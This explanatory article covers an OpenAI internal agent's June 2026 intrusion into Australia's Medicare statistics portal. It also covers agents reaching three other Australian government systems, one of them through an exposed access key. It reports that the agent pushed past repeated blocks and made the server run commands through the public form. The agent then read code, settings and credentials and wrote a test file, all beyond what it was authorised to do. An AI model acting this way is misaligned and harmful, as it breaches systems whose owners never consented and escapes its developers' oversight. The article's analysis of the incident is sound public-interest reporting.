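# The OpenAI agent's 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

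## Medicare's statistics portal and OpenAI's internal agent runs

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an AI agent run internally by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got past the access controls of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website, and read files that the site does not offer to the public. OpenAI had given the agent the research task of finding out how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The company found the intrusion in its records in August and first reported it on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it two weeks later, calling the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). On 10 November he announced a plan for an AI safety regulator, which would enforce standards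 backed by financial penalties (McGuirk, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

### Medicare and Services Australia

Medicare is Australia's universal public health insurance scheme. It began in February 1984, is open to all citizens and permanent residents, and pays part or all of the cost of most treatment, according to the encyclopedia article *Medicare (Australia)*. A patient pays nothing for a doctor's visit if the doctor "bulk bills" (accepts the government's payment as the whole fee). Otherwise, the patient may pay the doctor's own fee and get some of it back.

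The portal's statistics rely mainly on two lists. The Medicare Benefits Schedule gives every subsidised service an item number and a fee. Item 23, for example, is an ordinary visit to a general practitioner. Under the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, the government subsidises listed medicines and the patient pays a capped share of the price. OpenAI's question about skin medicines falls under this scheme.

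The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing manages the Medicare program. Services Australia, a separate federal agency that also runs the Centrelink welfare payments, registers patients and processes claims, and it has published counts of those claims for years. Services Australia runs the breached portal and is the agency OpenAI eventually wrote to, though some news reports have attributed the portal to the wrong agency (McGuirk calls it a health department website). The health department's own *Medicare statistics collection* has tables on bulk billing, service use and benefits paid, and refers readers to Services Australia for reports by item number.

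### How a visitor gets a table

Services Australia's portal provides statistics on the Medicare Benefits Schedule, the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, a parallel medicines scheme for veterans, the organ donor register and the immunisation register. The agency says the portal is for health professionals, researchers, journalists and the general public. State governments also direct readers to it. *Medicare statistics*, a page from South Australia's health department, links to the forms for customised reports on groups of services and of medicines.

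Anyone can use Services Australia's *Medicare Statistics* without an account. On the item reports page, a visitor types an item number (such as 23), a list (3,36,44) or a range (23-44), picks the remaining options from drop-down menus and presses "Create Report". The server then builds the table, which can take up to two minutes when traffic is heavy. Links in the report break the figures down further by patients' age range and gender, and the visitor can download the result into a spreadsheet.

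The figures follow rules that a careful reader has to know. Services Australia assigns a service to the month in which it processed the claim, so a visit on 30 June may well count as July. It assigns the service to a state by the patient's address at the time of the claim. Treatment of public patients in public hospitals is missing altogether. For rates per head the agency uses a simple formula:

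services per 100,000 people = (services processed in the month ÷ people enrolled in Medicare at the end of that month) × 100,000

The form returns only aggregate data, meaning totals for groups of people or services rather than records about individual patients. Even totals can identify someone when the group is small. Services Australia recently began letting claimants identify as non-binary, and its demographic reports replace the figure with an asterisk where too few people have done so. Researchers can get much more detailed data through a separate channel, down to "unit records" (one line per service or per patient). The catalogue entry *Medicare Benefits Schedule Statistics* explains that this data is released only under terms and conditions meant to keep the release within the law.

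The portal may not have had the figure OpenAI wanted in the form the task required. Its standard reports, also in Services Australia's *Medicare Statistics*, include a table of medicine benefits by period and state, sorted by a classification that groups drugs by the part of the body they act on. Skin medicines have their own class, so a visitor can get a total for Victoria and, with a population figure, work out spending per person. But the question was about communities within Victoria, and those tables don't break the figures down below state level. The portal's historical tables by federal electorate cover doctors' services, not medicines, and end in 2011. A human researcher who ran into that gap could have requested the figure from Services Australia, which invites requests for statistics that are not on the website.

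The portal generates reports on request. Each time a visitor submits the form, a program on the server processes the entries. A site of this kind has to accept input from strangers, so its safety depends on the program treating that input only as a request for a report. The same server also holds files that visitors have no reason to see, such as the program's source code and settings. The agent reached non-public files of this kind through the public form.

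### Agents and the software around them

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to software, called a harness, that acts on some of that text, so the model can carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The harness supplies the tools and the network connection, sets the limits, and keeps the log.

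For a question like the one about skin medicines, a run would go roughly like this. The model writes a search query, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes an instruction to open one of the results, and the harness fetches the page. If the page has a form, the model can write entries for the harness to submit. If the site returns an error, the harness adds that to the input too, and the model may then write a different search, choose a different website or, where the harness provides a command line, write code that sends requests directly to the server. The loop continues until the model gives an answer or the harness stops it. No person has to approve the steps unless the developer has built in that requirement.

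An agent's ability to affect the outside world therefore depends as much on the harness as on the model. A harness without a network connection should keep even a very capable model off other people's servers. If the harness provides open internet access, a command line and plenty of time, whether the model stays off those servers depends heavily on its training.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, distinguishes agents from older AI systems in much the same way. Older systems mostly generate information for a person to review, whereas agents make decisions, use tools and take actions "with limited human intervention". Its advice to organisations that use agents is mostly about harnesses. It recommends giving an agent the fewest permissions that the task needs, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, logging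 and monitoring what the agent does, isolating it from other systems, and having a means of halting it. The Directorate published this on 24 July 2026, five weeks after an OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare portal and nearly seven weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia.

### Why OpenAI had an agent looking up Australian health spending

According to OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". In an internal run of this kind, a developer trains or tests its own model, before or apart from any public release. No customer had asked the question about skin medicines.

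An agent's behaviour can look the same from the outside in training and evaluation. In both, the developer gives a model tasks and scores the results, but only training uses those results to change the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed to a common training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer sets tasks whose answers a computer can check, rewards correct answers, and adjusts the model to make whatever it did on successful attempts more likely. Spending per person suits this method because the answer is a number. But if the check covers only the number, a model that got it by an improper route receives the same reward as one that read a published table. Willison was writing about a different OpenAI incident, and suspected that the training setting was key to what went wrong. OpenAI's phrase covers both training and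 evaluation, so it does not establish whether the Medicare task was scored this way.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reprints much of the company's explanation. OpenAI says it draws tasks from research questions on many subjects, modelled on the detailed questions users might ask, so that the model learns to find, interpret and analyse public information. It expected the agent to work from "publicly published statistics". The stated purpose was ordinary, since people do ask chatbots such questions, and a model that has never practised on hard-to-use government websites will probably be bad at using them.

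Developers have a practical reason to let such an agent onto the live internet. They can train on saved copies of millions of web pages without harming anyone, but a saved copy of the Medicare portal would contain mostly an empty form, because the server generates the tables only on request. To practise on sites like that, the agent needs either the real site or a convincing imitation, which takes work to build. If it uses the real site, its mistakes affect a server whose owner never agreed to take part. Gibson reports that OpenAI has since strengthened its network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and added controls to block live internet access.

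OpenAI described the model used in the June run as experimental, for internal use only, not intended for release, and "without the full set of safeguards" that its public products have. Such safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and running filters that block dangerous activity. A developer sometimes has good reason to leave them off. For example, it can't measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses the test. That reasoning applies much less obviously to a question about the cost of skin medicines, where nobody was trying to find out whether the model could break into anything.

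OpenAI later searched its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Staff could not follow that many runs as they happened, so a breach that did not trigger an automatic alarm could go unnoticed in the logs until someone had a reason to look.

In July 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI researchers use to share models and data. This led OpenAI to search its older training and evaluation logs for other organisations its agents had affected, and by 12 August it had documented the Medicare case.

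### The Australian bodies involved

Katy Gallagher is the minister responsible for Services Australia. Most of what the public knows about the government's handling of the breach comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that she released in parliament on 23 November.

The Australian Signals Directorate collects foreign electronic intelligence and defends Australian networks. Services Australia reported OpenAI's notification to the Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, and the Directorate assisted the forensic investigation of the portal. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, a senior official supported by the National Office of Cyber Security, organises the response to serious cyber incidents across departments, agencies and affected organisations, while the Directorate does most of the technical work.

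The Australian AI Safety Institute is newer, announced by the government in November 2025 to test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, so a breach by an AI model fell within its field. All three bodies joined Services Australia and the government's Office of AI on the taskforce that Albanese set up under his own department on 24 September. The taskforce carried out the rapid review of the incident, and the government accepted all of the review's recommendations in November.

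The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is part of parliament, not the government. "Joint" means that its members come from both houses, and "select" means that parliament created it for one subject. Its chair is Jo Briskey, a member of the governing Labor Party. Albanese referred the incident to the committee, which questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). The committee can call witnesses, publish their testimony and recommend new laws.

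None of the four can fine an AI company for what its agents do. Albanese said in September that the government would take urgent advice on whether anybody had committed an offence and whether to bring in the Australian Federal Police. In November, when he announced the regulator, it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

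## What the agent did on 18 June 2026

The only full record of the run is OpenAI's log, and no transcript of it appears to be public. Outsiders have to rely on the email OpenAI sent Services Australia on 10 September, Albanese's press conference in New York two weeks later, and the correspondence Gallagher released in November. These sources agree on the outline of what happened. The claim that met the most doubt at the time was that the agent had written files to a government server, but OpenAI had already reported this in its email.

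### The order of events

The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on Friday 19 June, according to Information Age's timeline, which is based on the released correspondence. It was about 11 am to noon on Thursday 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, which explains why Albanese and much of the press give the earlier date.

Neither Services Australia nor OpenAI noticed the intrusion as it happened. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the agency learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI, whose own staff had missed it on a working morning. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, considered this the biggest lesson of the affair. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes his warning that if a leading AI company can't "see its own agent poking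 at a third-party system in real time", other organisations should assume that they can't either, unless they monitor their agents as they act.

The agent began with an ordinary lookup. Albanese described the task as internet research on public spending on medicines, which fits OpenAI's question about skin medicines in Victoria.

Before it turned to the Medicare portal, the agent tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the federal agency that compiles national health statistics and a sensible place to look for a figure on medicine spending. According to Information Age's timeline, however, the agent tried to get non-public medical data there and failed. If the timeline is right, the agent was already seeking more than published statistics before it reached the portal, so the breach was not just a matter of one odd request to one unusually insecure website.

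It is much less clear how the agent tried to get non-public data from the Institute. It could have done anything from requesting the address of a restricted file to probing the server for a flaw. OpenAI included the Institute in its list of affected bodies, which appears in SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), but that entry may also reflect other runs.

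In the Prime Minister of Australia's transcript of the press conference, Albanese said the agent then met "repeated blocks", tried "alternative ways" to get the information and ended up with unauthorised access to other areas of the site.

How bad the agent's persistence looks depends on what the "blocks" were and where they came from. A website may turn a request away because the page needs a login, too many requests have come from one address, the traffic looks automated, or the form can't interpret an entry. A login page is a fairly clear sign that a visitor needs permission, whereas any persistent human researcher would try again after an error about a badly filled form. Albanese did not specify in his summary which kinds of block the agent met, or whether they came from the Institute's site, the portal or both.

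One of the alternatives worked. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent "scaled the fence", according to SBS News. The image fits in that the agent came in from the public side and used no stolen credentials. But it may mislead, because people usually know when they are climbing a fence, and only the log could show whether the model registered a boundary at all.

It is also unclear whether the agent came up with the spending figure. The portal's standard reports probably lacked it, and getting further into the server would have helped only if the underlying data was stored there.

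### A flaw in the public form

According to OpenAI's email, the model found a way to "make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting ...", and needed no account or password to do it.

A sound reporting program only looks up what a visitor types, and returns an error if the entry makes no sense. A program becomes vulnerable when it passes the visitor's text to a component that can carry out instructions, without keeping that text separate from the instructions around it. A visitor can then word an entry so that the server does something other than produce a report.

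Imagine an office where a clerk reads every request slip over a loudspeaker and the staff do whatever they hear. A visitor who writes "item 23" gets a table of statistics, and one who writes "item 23, and bring me the staff manual" gets the manual as well. The clerk has followed the procedure and nobody has broken in. The mistake was to let strangers' words reach staff who treat them as orders.

Security engineers call this kind of flaw "injection". When an outsider can use one to run their own instructions on someone else's machine, engineers call this "remote code execution" and usually rank it among the most serious kinds of vulnerability. OpenAI's description fits remote code execution, but it doesn't show how much the agent could run. Some of these flaws let an outsider run almost anything, while others expose only a few functions.

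The flaw was worse for Services Australia because using it required no password. If it had worked only for people with accounts, the agency would have had a list of suspects and could have closed accounts while it looked for a repair. The portal's form is open to the whole internet, so anyone who discovered the same trick could have used it. The flaw also seems to have stayed open all winter. Services Australia's security staff began checking OpenAI's report on 14 September, more than 12 weeks after the agent's visit. They confirmed the vulnerability the next day with help from penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

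An intruder's access through such a flaw depends on the permissions of the program that runs the instructions. A reporting program has to read its own code and settings, and often writes temporary files while it builds a table. Permission to do these things would cover everything that OpenAI reported the agent doing on the server. Neither OpenAI nor Albanese described the agent gaining administrator access, and Albanese said that the evidence available in September showed no "broader compromise to the Services Australia network".

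OpenAI's Kwon told the parliamentary committee in October that the breaches in Australia were accidental and "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The portal breach plausibly was unsophisticated, since injection is one of the oldest problems in web security and programmers have had standard defences against it for decades. But that isn't very reassuring, because government websites are full of old software, and an agent that can find one old, well-understood flaw while looking for something else will find many more.

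### What the agent read and wrote

OpenAI gave its inventory in two instalments, the email in September and a public statement after Albanese's press conference. Together they come to this:

- parts of the portal's internal program files
- parts of its settings
- a list of files on the server, including internal file names
- aggregate health statistics
- a small test file, which the agent created and then read back.

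The settings are potentially the most sensitive of these, because programs often keep their database passwords there. An intruder who finds those passwords can move from a harmless system to a much more important one. OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, which would mean that the parts it read contained none. The program files matter because anyone who has the code can study it at leisure for further flaws. An agent's harness normally logs what a server sends back, so OpenAI presumably ended up with copies of some of the portal's code and settings in its records.

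For a statistics site, the list of files is mostly trivial by comparison, but an outsider can still learn from file names how a system is organised and where to look next.

The test file did no known damage, but it demonstrated a serious weakness. People who look for vulnerabilities often leave a harmless file on a server and read it back. This proves that their instructions run there and that they can change things on the machine as well as read them, which an attacker would need to do to plant something harmful. Neither OpenAI's description nor Albanese's covers what happened to the file afterwards.

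The "aggregate health statistics" are harder to identify. Anybody can get aggregate statistics from the portal by filling in the form, and the agent may have done so for part of its visit. Albanese spoke of "public and non-public" files, and Information Age writes that the agent retrieved public and non-public data. The statistics may all have been public, and the non-public material may have been only the portal's own code, settings and file names. Alternatively, the agent may have seen tables that the site does not offer. The two instalments of OpenAI's inventory are consistent with either possibility.

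No account describes the agent reading anyone's medical records. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. It repeated the point about patient records in its first public response, according to *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026). On the same day, Albanese said, slightly more cautiously, that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". By the October hearing, Pearlman reports, OpenAI was stating without qualification that no personal health records or sensitive data had been accessed.

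Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the portal as "containing private information", whereas Albanese called its contents non-sensitive. They agree that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. They may have used "private" to mean "not public", which would be accurate for the code and settings. Albanese's description better fits the portal's purpose, since Services Australia uses it to publish totals.

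OpenAI is unusually well placed to know what its agent read, because it should have a log of each instruction the agent sent and each reply that came back. The victim of an intrusion usually has only the traces left on its own server. OpenAI's finding of "no evidence" is therefore stronger than the same finding would be from an agency working from three-month-old server records. But OpenAI was reviewing its own conduct, and the finding's value depends on how complete the log is and how carefully staff searched it.

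### OpenAI's account beside Albanese's

The table compares the two accounts of the facts. OpenAI's column combines the September email with the company's public statements.

| Point | OpenAI | Albanese, 24 September | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the run | Internal research task on health spending | OpenAI's research team, using an internal model to research medicine spending | Both affirm it |
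| Way in | Instructions sent through the public form, with no account or password | "Alternative ways" after repeated blocks | Compatible; Services Australia confirmed the flaw |
| Material read | Parts of program files and settings, a list of files, aggregate statistics | Public and non-public files | Both affirm non-public access; OpenAI supplied the detail |
| Writing to the server | One small test file (email only) | "Writing files", on Services Australia's advice | The email settles that the agent wrote to the server; number and purpose remain unclear |
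| Personal information | No evidence of access | None believed to have been accessed | Both affirm it |
| Passwords and other credentials | No evidence of access | Not in his summary | OpenAI only |
| Deleted data or a way back in | No evidence of either | Not in his summary | OpenAI only |
| Spread to the agency's wider network | Not in the email's list of findings | No evidence of it | Albanese only |

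The Australian government and OpenAI had little to dispute about where the run came from or whether patients' records were safe, but their public statements differed on writing to the server. Citing advice from Services Australia, Albanese told reporters that the agent had been "writing files as well to the internal server", and that investigators were looking into it further. OpenAI's statement that day mentioned only "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". From those two statements alone, a reader would have concluded that the prime minister was alleging something the company did not admit.

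*OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), published by the technology site Novaknown, called the writing of files the most serious-sounding part of the story and the least independently supported. This was a fair reading on 24 September. But the email OpenAI had sent the agency two weeks before Albanese spoke, which ABC News later obtained, had already disclosed the test file. OpenAI's subsequent statement to the press was accurate as far as it went, but it omitted the writing of files, the program files and the settings, the three items that make the episode look most like an intrusion.

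Some of Albanese's wording differs from OpenAI's email. He said "files", but OpenAI reported only one. He also said "internal server", which many listeners would take to mean a machine deep inside the agency's network, while the email was about the server behind the public form. He was probably talking about the same machine, since he also said there was no broader compromise of the network.

He also said that the agent wrote the files "in order to do this", meaning to get at the information. OpenAI's word "test" suggests that the agent was checking whether the method worked. Both may describe the same event, because checking that a method works is a normal step towards using it. But if the agent wrote several files and relied on them to extract data, OpenAI's email understated what happened.

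The two accounts may also share a single source. Services Australia had OpenAI's email, so its advice to the prime minister may have repeated what the company reported. Or its staff or the Australian Signals Directorate may have found traces of the files on the server themselves. Albanese's remarks are consistent with both. Such traces would be independent evidence of what the agent wrote. Without them, almost everything known about the agent's actions inside the portal comes from OpenAI.

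### What is known about the model

The email attributes the access to "an OpenAI model". Kwon and the company's apology use the plural "models" because they cover several Australian websites, and some news reports have repeated the plural when describing the Medicare breach.

Reports differ on whether the run was part of training or evaluation, and OpenAI's own wording could mean either. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) places the breach during training, while Pearlman reports that OpenAI placed it during evaluation.

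News reports into December describe the model as "internal", "experimental" or "unreleased" but don't name it. This makes it hard to compare the model's behaviour in June with what OpenAI has published about its other models, or to tell whether a later product derives from it. A company can leave a model unreleased and still use the lessons from it, or even its outputs, to train the next one.

The agent's instructions are a bigger gap in what is known. OpenAI has said that it expected the agent to use publicly published statistics, but this doesn't show that the prompt told it to. Kwon said in his opening statement to the committee that the models had accessed Australian sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI's written apology a week earlier said instead that the models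 had accessed the sites in ways they were "not authorised to".

"Not authorised" means that the agent lacked the website owner's permission. "Not directed" means that OpenAI did not order the agent to break in, which hardly anybody had alleged. It does not show that OpenAI told the agent to stay out of non-public systems, or to stop and report back when a site refused a request. If OpenAI had given a firm instruction of that kind, the agent disobeyed it. Otherwise, OpenAI had failed to forbid what the agent did, which would call for a different fix.

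Little is public about the tools, either. It would help to know whether the agent had a command line, how long it could keep trying, and whether the harness had any rule about government sites. Those details could help explain how the agent went from searching for a spending figure to reaching a server's settings.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers usually log it. This text is not a perfect guide to why a model does something, but it could show whether the model had noted that the files were off limits, or had treated the refusals as technical faults to work around. OpenAI evidently looked at some record of the run before it reached a verdict, since Coker reports that a spokesperson told the BBC the company had found the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity", meaning conduct that conflicted with what the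 developer intended. The company's email also offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", which could include parts of the log.

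## Whether the access was a hack

Albanese called the incident a hack, and most of the press followed him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described it as "the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website". OpenAI used milder wording in the statement that Gibson reprints, writing that its model had "discovered a way to gain non-public access to the service". Some security researchers doubted at first that the agent had needed to hack anything.

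OpenAI's later disclosures have mostly settled the factual part of this disagreement. The rest comes from different uses of the word "hack", which can mean using a system without permission, defeating a technical barrier or stealing secrets. The Medicare incident fits some of these meanings better than others.

### Permission, barriers and secrets

Unauthorised access means using a system in a way its owner has not agreed to. Owners of public websites give most of their permission implicitly. An owner who puts a form on a page, for example, is inviting anyone to fill it in. That permission covers little beyond the use offered.

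Defeating a technical barrier means getting past something in the software that should have stopped you, or making the software do something its owner never intended. This is separate from acting without permission. A hired penetration tester defeats barriers with the owner's permission, and a clerk who uses her own password to look up a neighbour's file without permission doesn't defeat any.

Theft of secret data means copying information that its holder keeps confidential because its release could hurt someone. Most people who hear "Medicare hack" probably fear this.

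The agent's access was clearly without permission, as OpenAI has admitted. If OpenAI is right that the agent made the server carry out instructions through the public form, it also defeated a technical barrier. The label "hack" fits worst where it implies theft of secrets, and the term "non-public" has caused some of the confusion. A file is non-public whenever its owner doesn't offer it to the public, so the term covers both a cancer register and the settings of a chart-drawing program. *OpenAI caught in Medicare 'hack', Australian PM reveals* (Hopewell, 2026) made the documents sound confidential by reporting that they were "not for public consumption". Albanese did not contradict himself when he announced that the agent had read non-public files and also described the portal's information as "non-sensitive", as quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

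Credentials may be an exception. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence of access to credentials, but its statement from the end of that month, which Gibson reprints, says the model retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" at Services Australia. These accounts conflict if "credentials" means the same thing in both. The later one is probably more accurate, since OpenAI had had more time to review the run and had no obvious reason to make its own conduct look worse.

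How much this matters depends on what the credentials opened, which OpenAI did not specify. In the same statement, OpenAI uses "credentials" for something that a crime-mapping site in New South Wales sends to visitors' browsers so that its map will work. If the Medicare credentials were of that kind, the agent took nothing worth protecting. If they were working passwords, such as a database password, it took secret data, although OpenAI has not reported that the agent used them to access anything else.

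### The argument that it was a hack

The argument for calling the access a hack has three premises: Services Australia limited what visitors could do, the agent reached those limits and kept going, and keeping going meant making the server do something the site did not offer.

Nobody seriously disputes that public access to the portal had limits. Services Australia offers the public a form that returns tables of statistics, but does not offer its source code. It didn't need to post a notice forbidding visitors to run commands, because that limit was obvious from what the portal offered.

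The claim that the agent encountered the limits and continued is less well supported. The "repeated blocks" Albanese mentioned may have come from another site, and the "difficulty obtaining that information" in OpenAI's statement could refer to an empty table.

The last premise has the best support. OpenAI reported that its model ran commands and wrote files, and Services Australia's staff confirmed that the flaw existed.

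It helps to try the premises on simpler cases with a human at the keyboard.

Suppose a council publishes its annual report at a web address ending in "2025", and a curious resident changes the number to "2026", an unlisted address, and gets next year's report before its release. The council presumably didn't want that. But calling it a hack would mostly spare the council some embarrassment, because nothing blocked the resident and the server sent the file at the address requested, as web servers normally do.

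A scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, is harder to classify. Many site owners post a file asking automated visitors to stay away, and some also block traffic that looks automated. A scraper that ignores the file goes against the owner's wishes. One that disguises itself as an ordinary browser also gets past a barrier, though a weak one. Even then, it gets pages that anyone could have read, from a server that is working normally. Calling the disguised version a hack, as some people would, is a loose use of the word.

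Almost any security engineer would call it a hack if a person typed text into a public form that made the server run commands. It would be a hack even if the server had not refused any earlier attempt, and even if the person used the commands only to read the server's clock.

| Case | Outside what the owner offered? | Went on after a refusal? | Made the server do something not on offer? | A hack? |
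|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an unlisted address | Probably | No | No | No |
| Scraping despite a block on bots | Yes | Yes | No | Only loosely |
| Making a form run commands | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| The agent at the Medicare portal | Yes | Yes, on Albanese's account | Yes, on OpenAI's account | Yes |

The form case shows that we can call the access a hack without relying on the shaky premise about refusals. It was a hack because of what the agent made the server do. Whether the agent ignored a string of refusals still matters a good deal for judging its training and supervision.

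### The open guest entrance

Martin (2026) made the best argument against calling the access a hack in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, an investigation based on archived copies of the site. The portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signs in any visitor automatically. The site's code then directed users of the live statistics service to the guest entrance. An agent that got in without a password may simply have followed the site's directions.

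The archive also suggested ordinary explanations for the more alarming details. The file that directed visitors to the guest entrance contained the server's internal path structure, so anyone who read it could have learned internal file names. Since at least 2018, the portal had also saved a date-stamped image to a temporary folder each time a visitor requested a chart, so an agent could have "written files" to a government server by requesting one.

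Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubted that the access was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". He could not understand why an AI agent reading a website was getting so much attention when the FBI appeared to have just suffered one of the most consequential data breaches in history.

This was a sensible reading of the public evidence on 25 September, when neither Albanese nor OpenAI had described the technique, but it has since become less convincing. Guest access explains how a visitor reaches the reporting program, but Novaknown had pointed out on 24 September that it was no evidence that everything on the server was open. The test file in OpenAI's email, which Information Age quotes, is also different from a chart the portal saves itself. According to the later statement, the model also reviewed the service's source code.

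If the Medicare portal had simply served the files, OpenAI would also have had good reason to say so in its defence. It made no such claim about the portal, though it did about the Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI told Australians that its agents' access to the Institute "seemed consistent with public access" and so fell below its threshold for disclosure.

The objection is partly right. The agent does not seem to have broken through a login, because ordinary visitors didn't need one, and Smalley and Greig's phrase "penetrating cybersecurity protections" suggests sturdier defences than the portal is known to have had. But every successful injection attack exploits a missing or broken safeguard, and people have always called those attacks hacks. A purist might say that the agent defeated no barrier because the safeguard that should have confined visitors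 to reports didn't work, but the same reasoning would rule out those attacks too. Services Australia can fairly be criticised for the flaw, but that has little bearing on whether exploiting it was a hack.

### Harmless data and good intentions

Another objection is that the data was only aggregate. This is a valid point about harm, and it deserves more weight than it got in the first week of headlines. But the type of data doesn't affect how the agent got in, so it can't settle whether the access was a hack. The objection also leaves out the source code, the settings and the credentials, whatever they were.

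Much the same goes for the argument that the information is public anyway. Some of it already was, since the portal exists to give out statistics, and its own code may have given away the file names. Publishing the rest later further reduces the loss, because there is no secret left to protect, but it doesn't give permission retrospectively. Someone who gets into the Treasury's computers to read the budget a week early has done so without permission, even though the budget will be public a week later.

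Another objection concerns intent. To many people, a hack requires somebody who wants to break in, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted that. According to the company, the model was still trying to find the spending figure it had been asked for when it went through the source code, and neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had authorised those actions.

It would be fair to conclude that there was no attack, in the sense of an operation against Australia, and anyone who took that from the word "hack" was misled. But an accident usually means that an action went wrong, as with a slip of the hand or a mistyped address. Text that makes a server run commands has to be worded for that purpose, and the agent tried out its method with a test file. If an office junior is sent to fetch a leaflet and climbs through a window to get it, the junior has still gone in through the window, even though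 the employer didn't intend it and the junior wanted only the leaflet. Similarly, "hack" can describe what happened to the server while leaving open who, if anyone, is to blame. Criminal law has its own tests of intent, which may give a different answer.

### How much harm it did

The direct harm appears to have been small. The agent is not known to have read patients' records, deleted data or left itself a way back in. The credentials could make the harm greater, but owners can replace passwords they know have leaked.

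Martin found that the portal was offline on 25 September, which left researchers and journalists without its tables for at least that day. Services Australia did not respond to questions, so it isn't certain that the breach was the reason, but an agency that has just confirmed a flaw of this type has good cause to take the site down. The response also took staff time. According to Information Age's timeline, the agency's analysts worked overnight on validation before anyone had confirmed the vulnerability, and a forensic investigation followed.

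Services Australia arguably benefited overall, because it learned of a dangerous hole in a public website from a company that meant no harm instead of from a criminal. But organisations that want their systems tested agree in advance on what the tester may touch and when. Services Australia had no chance to set those terms, and the hole stayed open for months after the agent used it.

An intrusion can be serious even when the loss is small, because the size of the loss may depend heavily on luck. Once an outsider can run commands on a server, the damage depends on what the server holds, what else it connects to and what the outsider looks for. This server published totals. The agent was looking for a number and this was a plausible place to find it; as far as anyone knows, it did not choose the server for being harmless. The same method used on a hospital's booking form could have exposed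 patients' names. Airlines investigate near misses for the same reason.

The owner also can't tell at the time that the loss is small. An agency that finds a stranger has been running commands on its server has to investigate as though the worst had happened, and it pays for this whatever it finds.

Repetition also matters. A human burglar who finds nothing valuable may give up, but a developer runs its agents repeatedly, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. To use invented figures, if one run in 100 million ended with an agent executing commands on a stranger's server, two billion runs would produce 20 such intrusions. If one in 20 of those servers held something that could seriously hurt people, the developer should expect one grave breach and 19 that look as minor as this one. The true rates are unknown. Ciaran Martin's comparison with the FBI breach is right about the losses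 so far, but it doesn't address this risk. The FBI breach was worse for what it exposed, whereas the Medicare breach matters mainly because it arose from a routine question about the cost of skin medicines, and developers give their agents questions like that all the time.

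## Other government systems the agents reached

The Medicare portal was one of four Australian systems covered by OpenAI's September apology. The other three belong to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian Department of Health and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI says its agents were collecting statistics from all three and saw no individual's records. The agents did quite different things at each, which headlines about four "hacked" agencies obscure.

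### The three systems named with the portal

The New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research has a public online crime map. A visitor's browser fetches the map's data through an API (an interface for exchanging data between programs), using credentials supplied by the site. According to the OpenAI statement that Gibson reprints, a model researching crime statistics sent requests through this tool, and the bureau's system returned its application configuration, operational jobs and logs, and website metadata. The state government confirmed in September that the incident had affected the bureau, but the details of the incident come from OpenAI.

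The model probably got more than the bureau meant to offer, since nobody needs a server's job logs to look at a crime map. But according to OpenAI, the server answered the model's requests without any trickery. That is closer to guessing an unlisted web address than to the Medicare portal breach.

In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key, effectively a password for programs. They used it to query the Victorian Agency for Health Information's reporting system and retrieved aggregate survey statistics and part of the system's configuration. OpenAI called it "unclear" how much of this was meant to be public, since that depends on the agency's policies. That uncertainty is reasonable, because a site may give out a key deliberately, as the crime map does, or leak a staff key by mistake. But if this key was leaked, the agents used a credential that nobody had given them, and the fact that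 it was exposed would do little to excuse that.

Agents downloaded aggregate statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, partly through other companies' browsing and download services, and queried the data behind the Institute's charts. OpenAI believes all of this data was public. The agents also tried and failed to bypass access controls.

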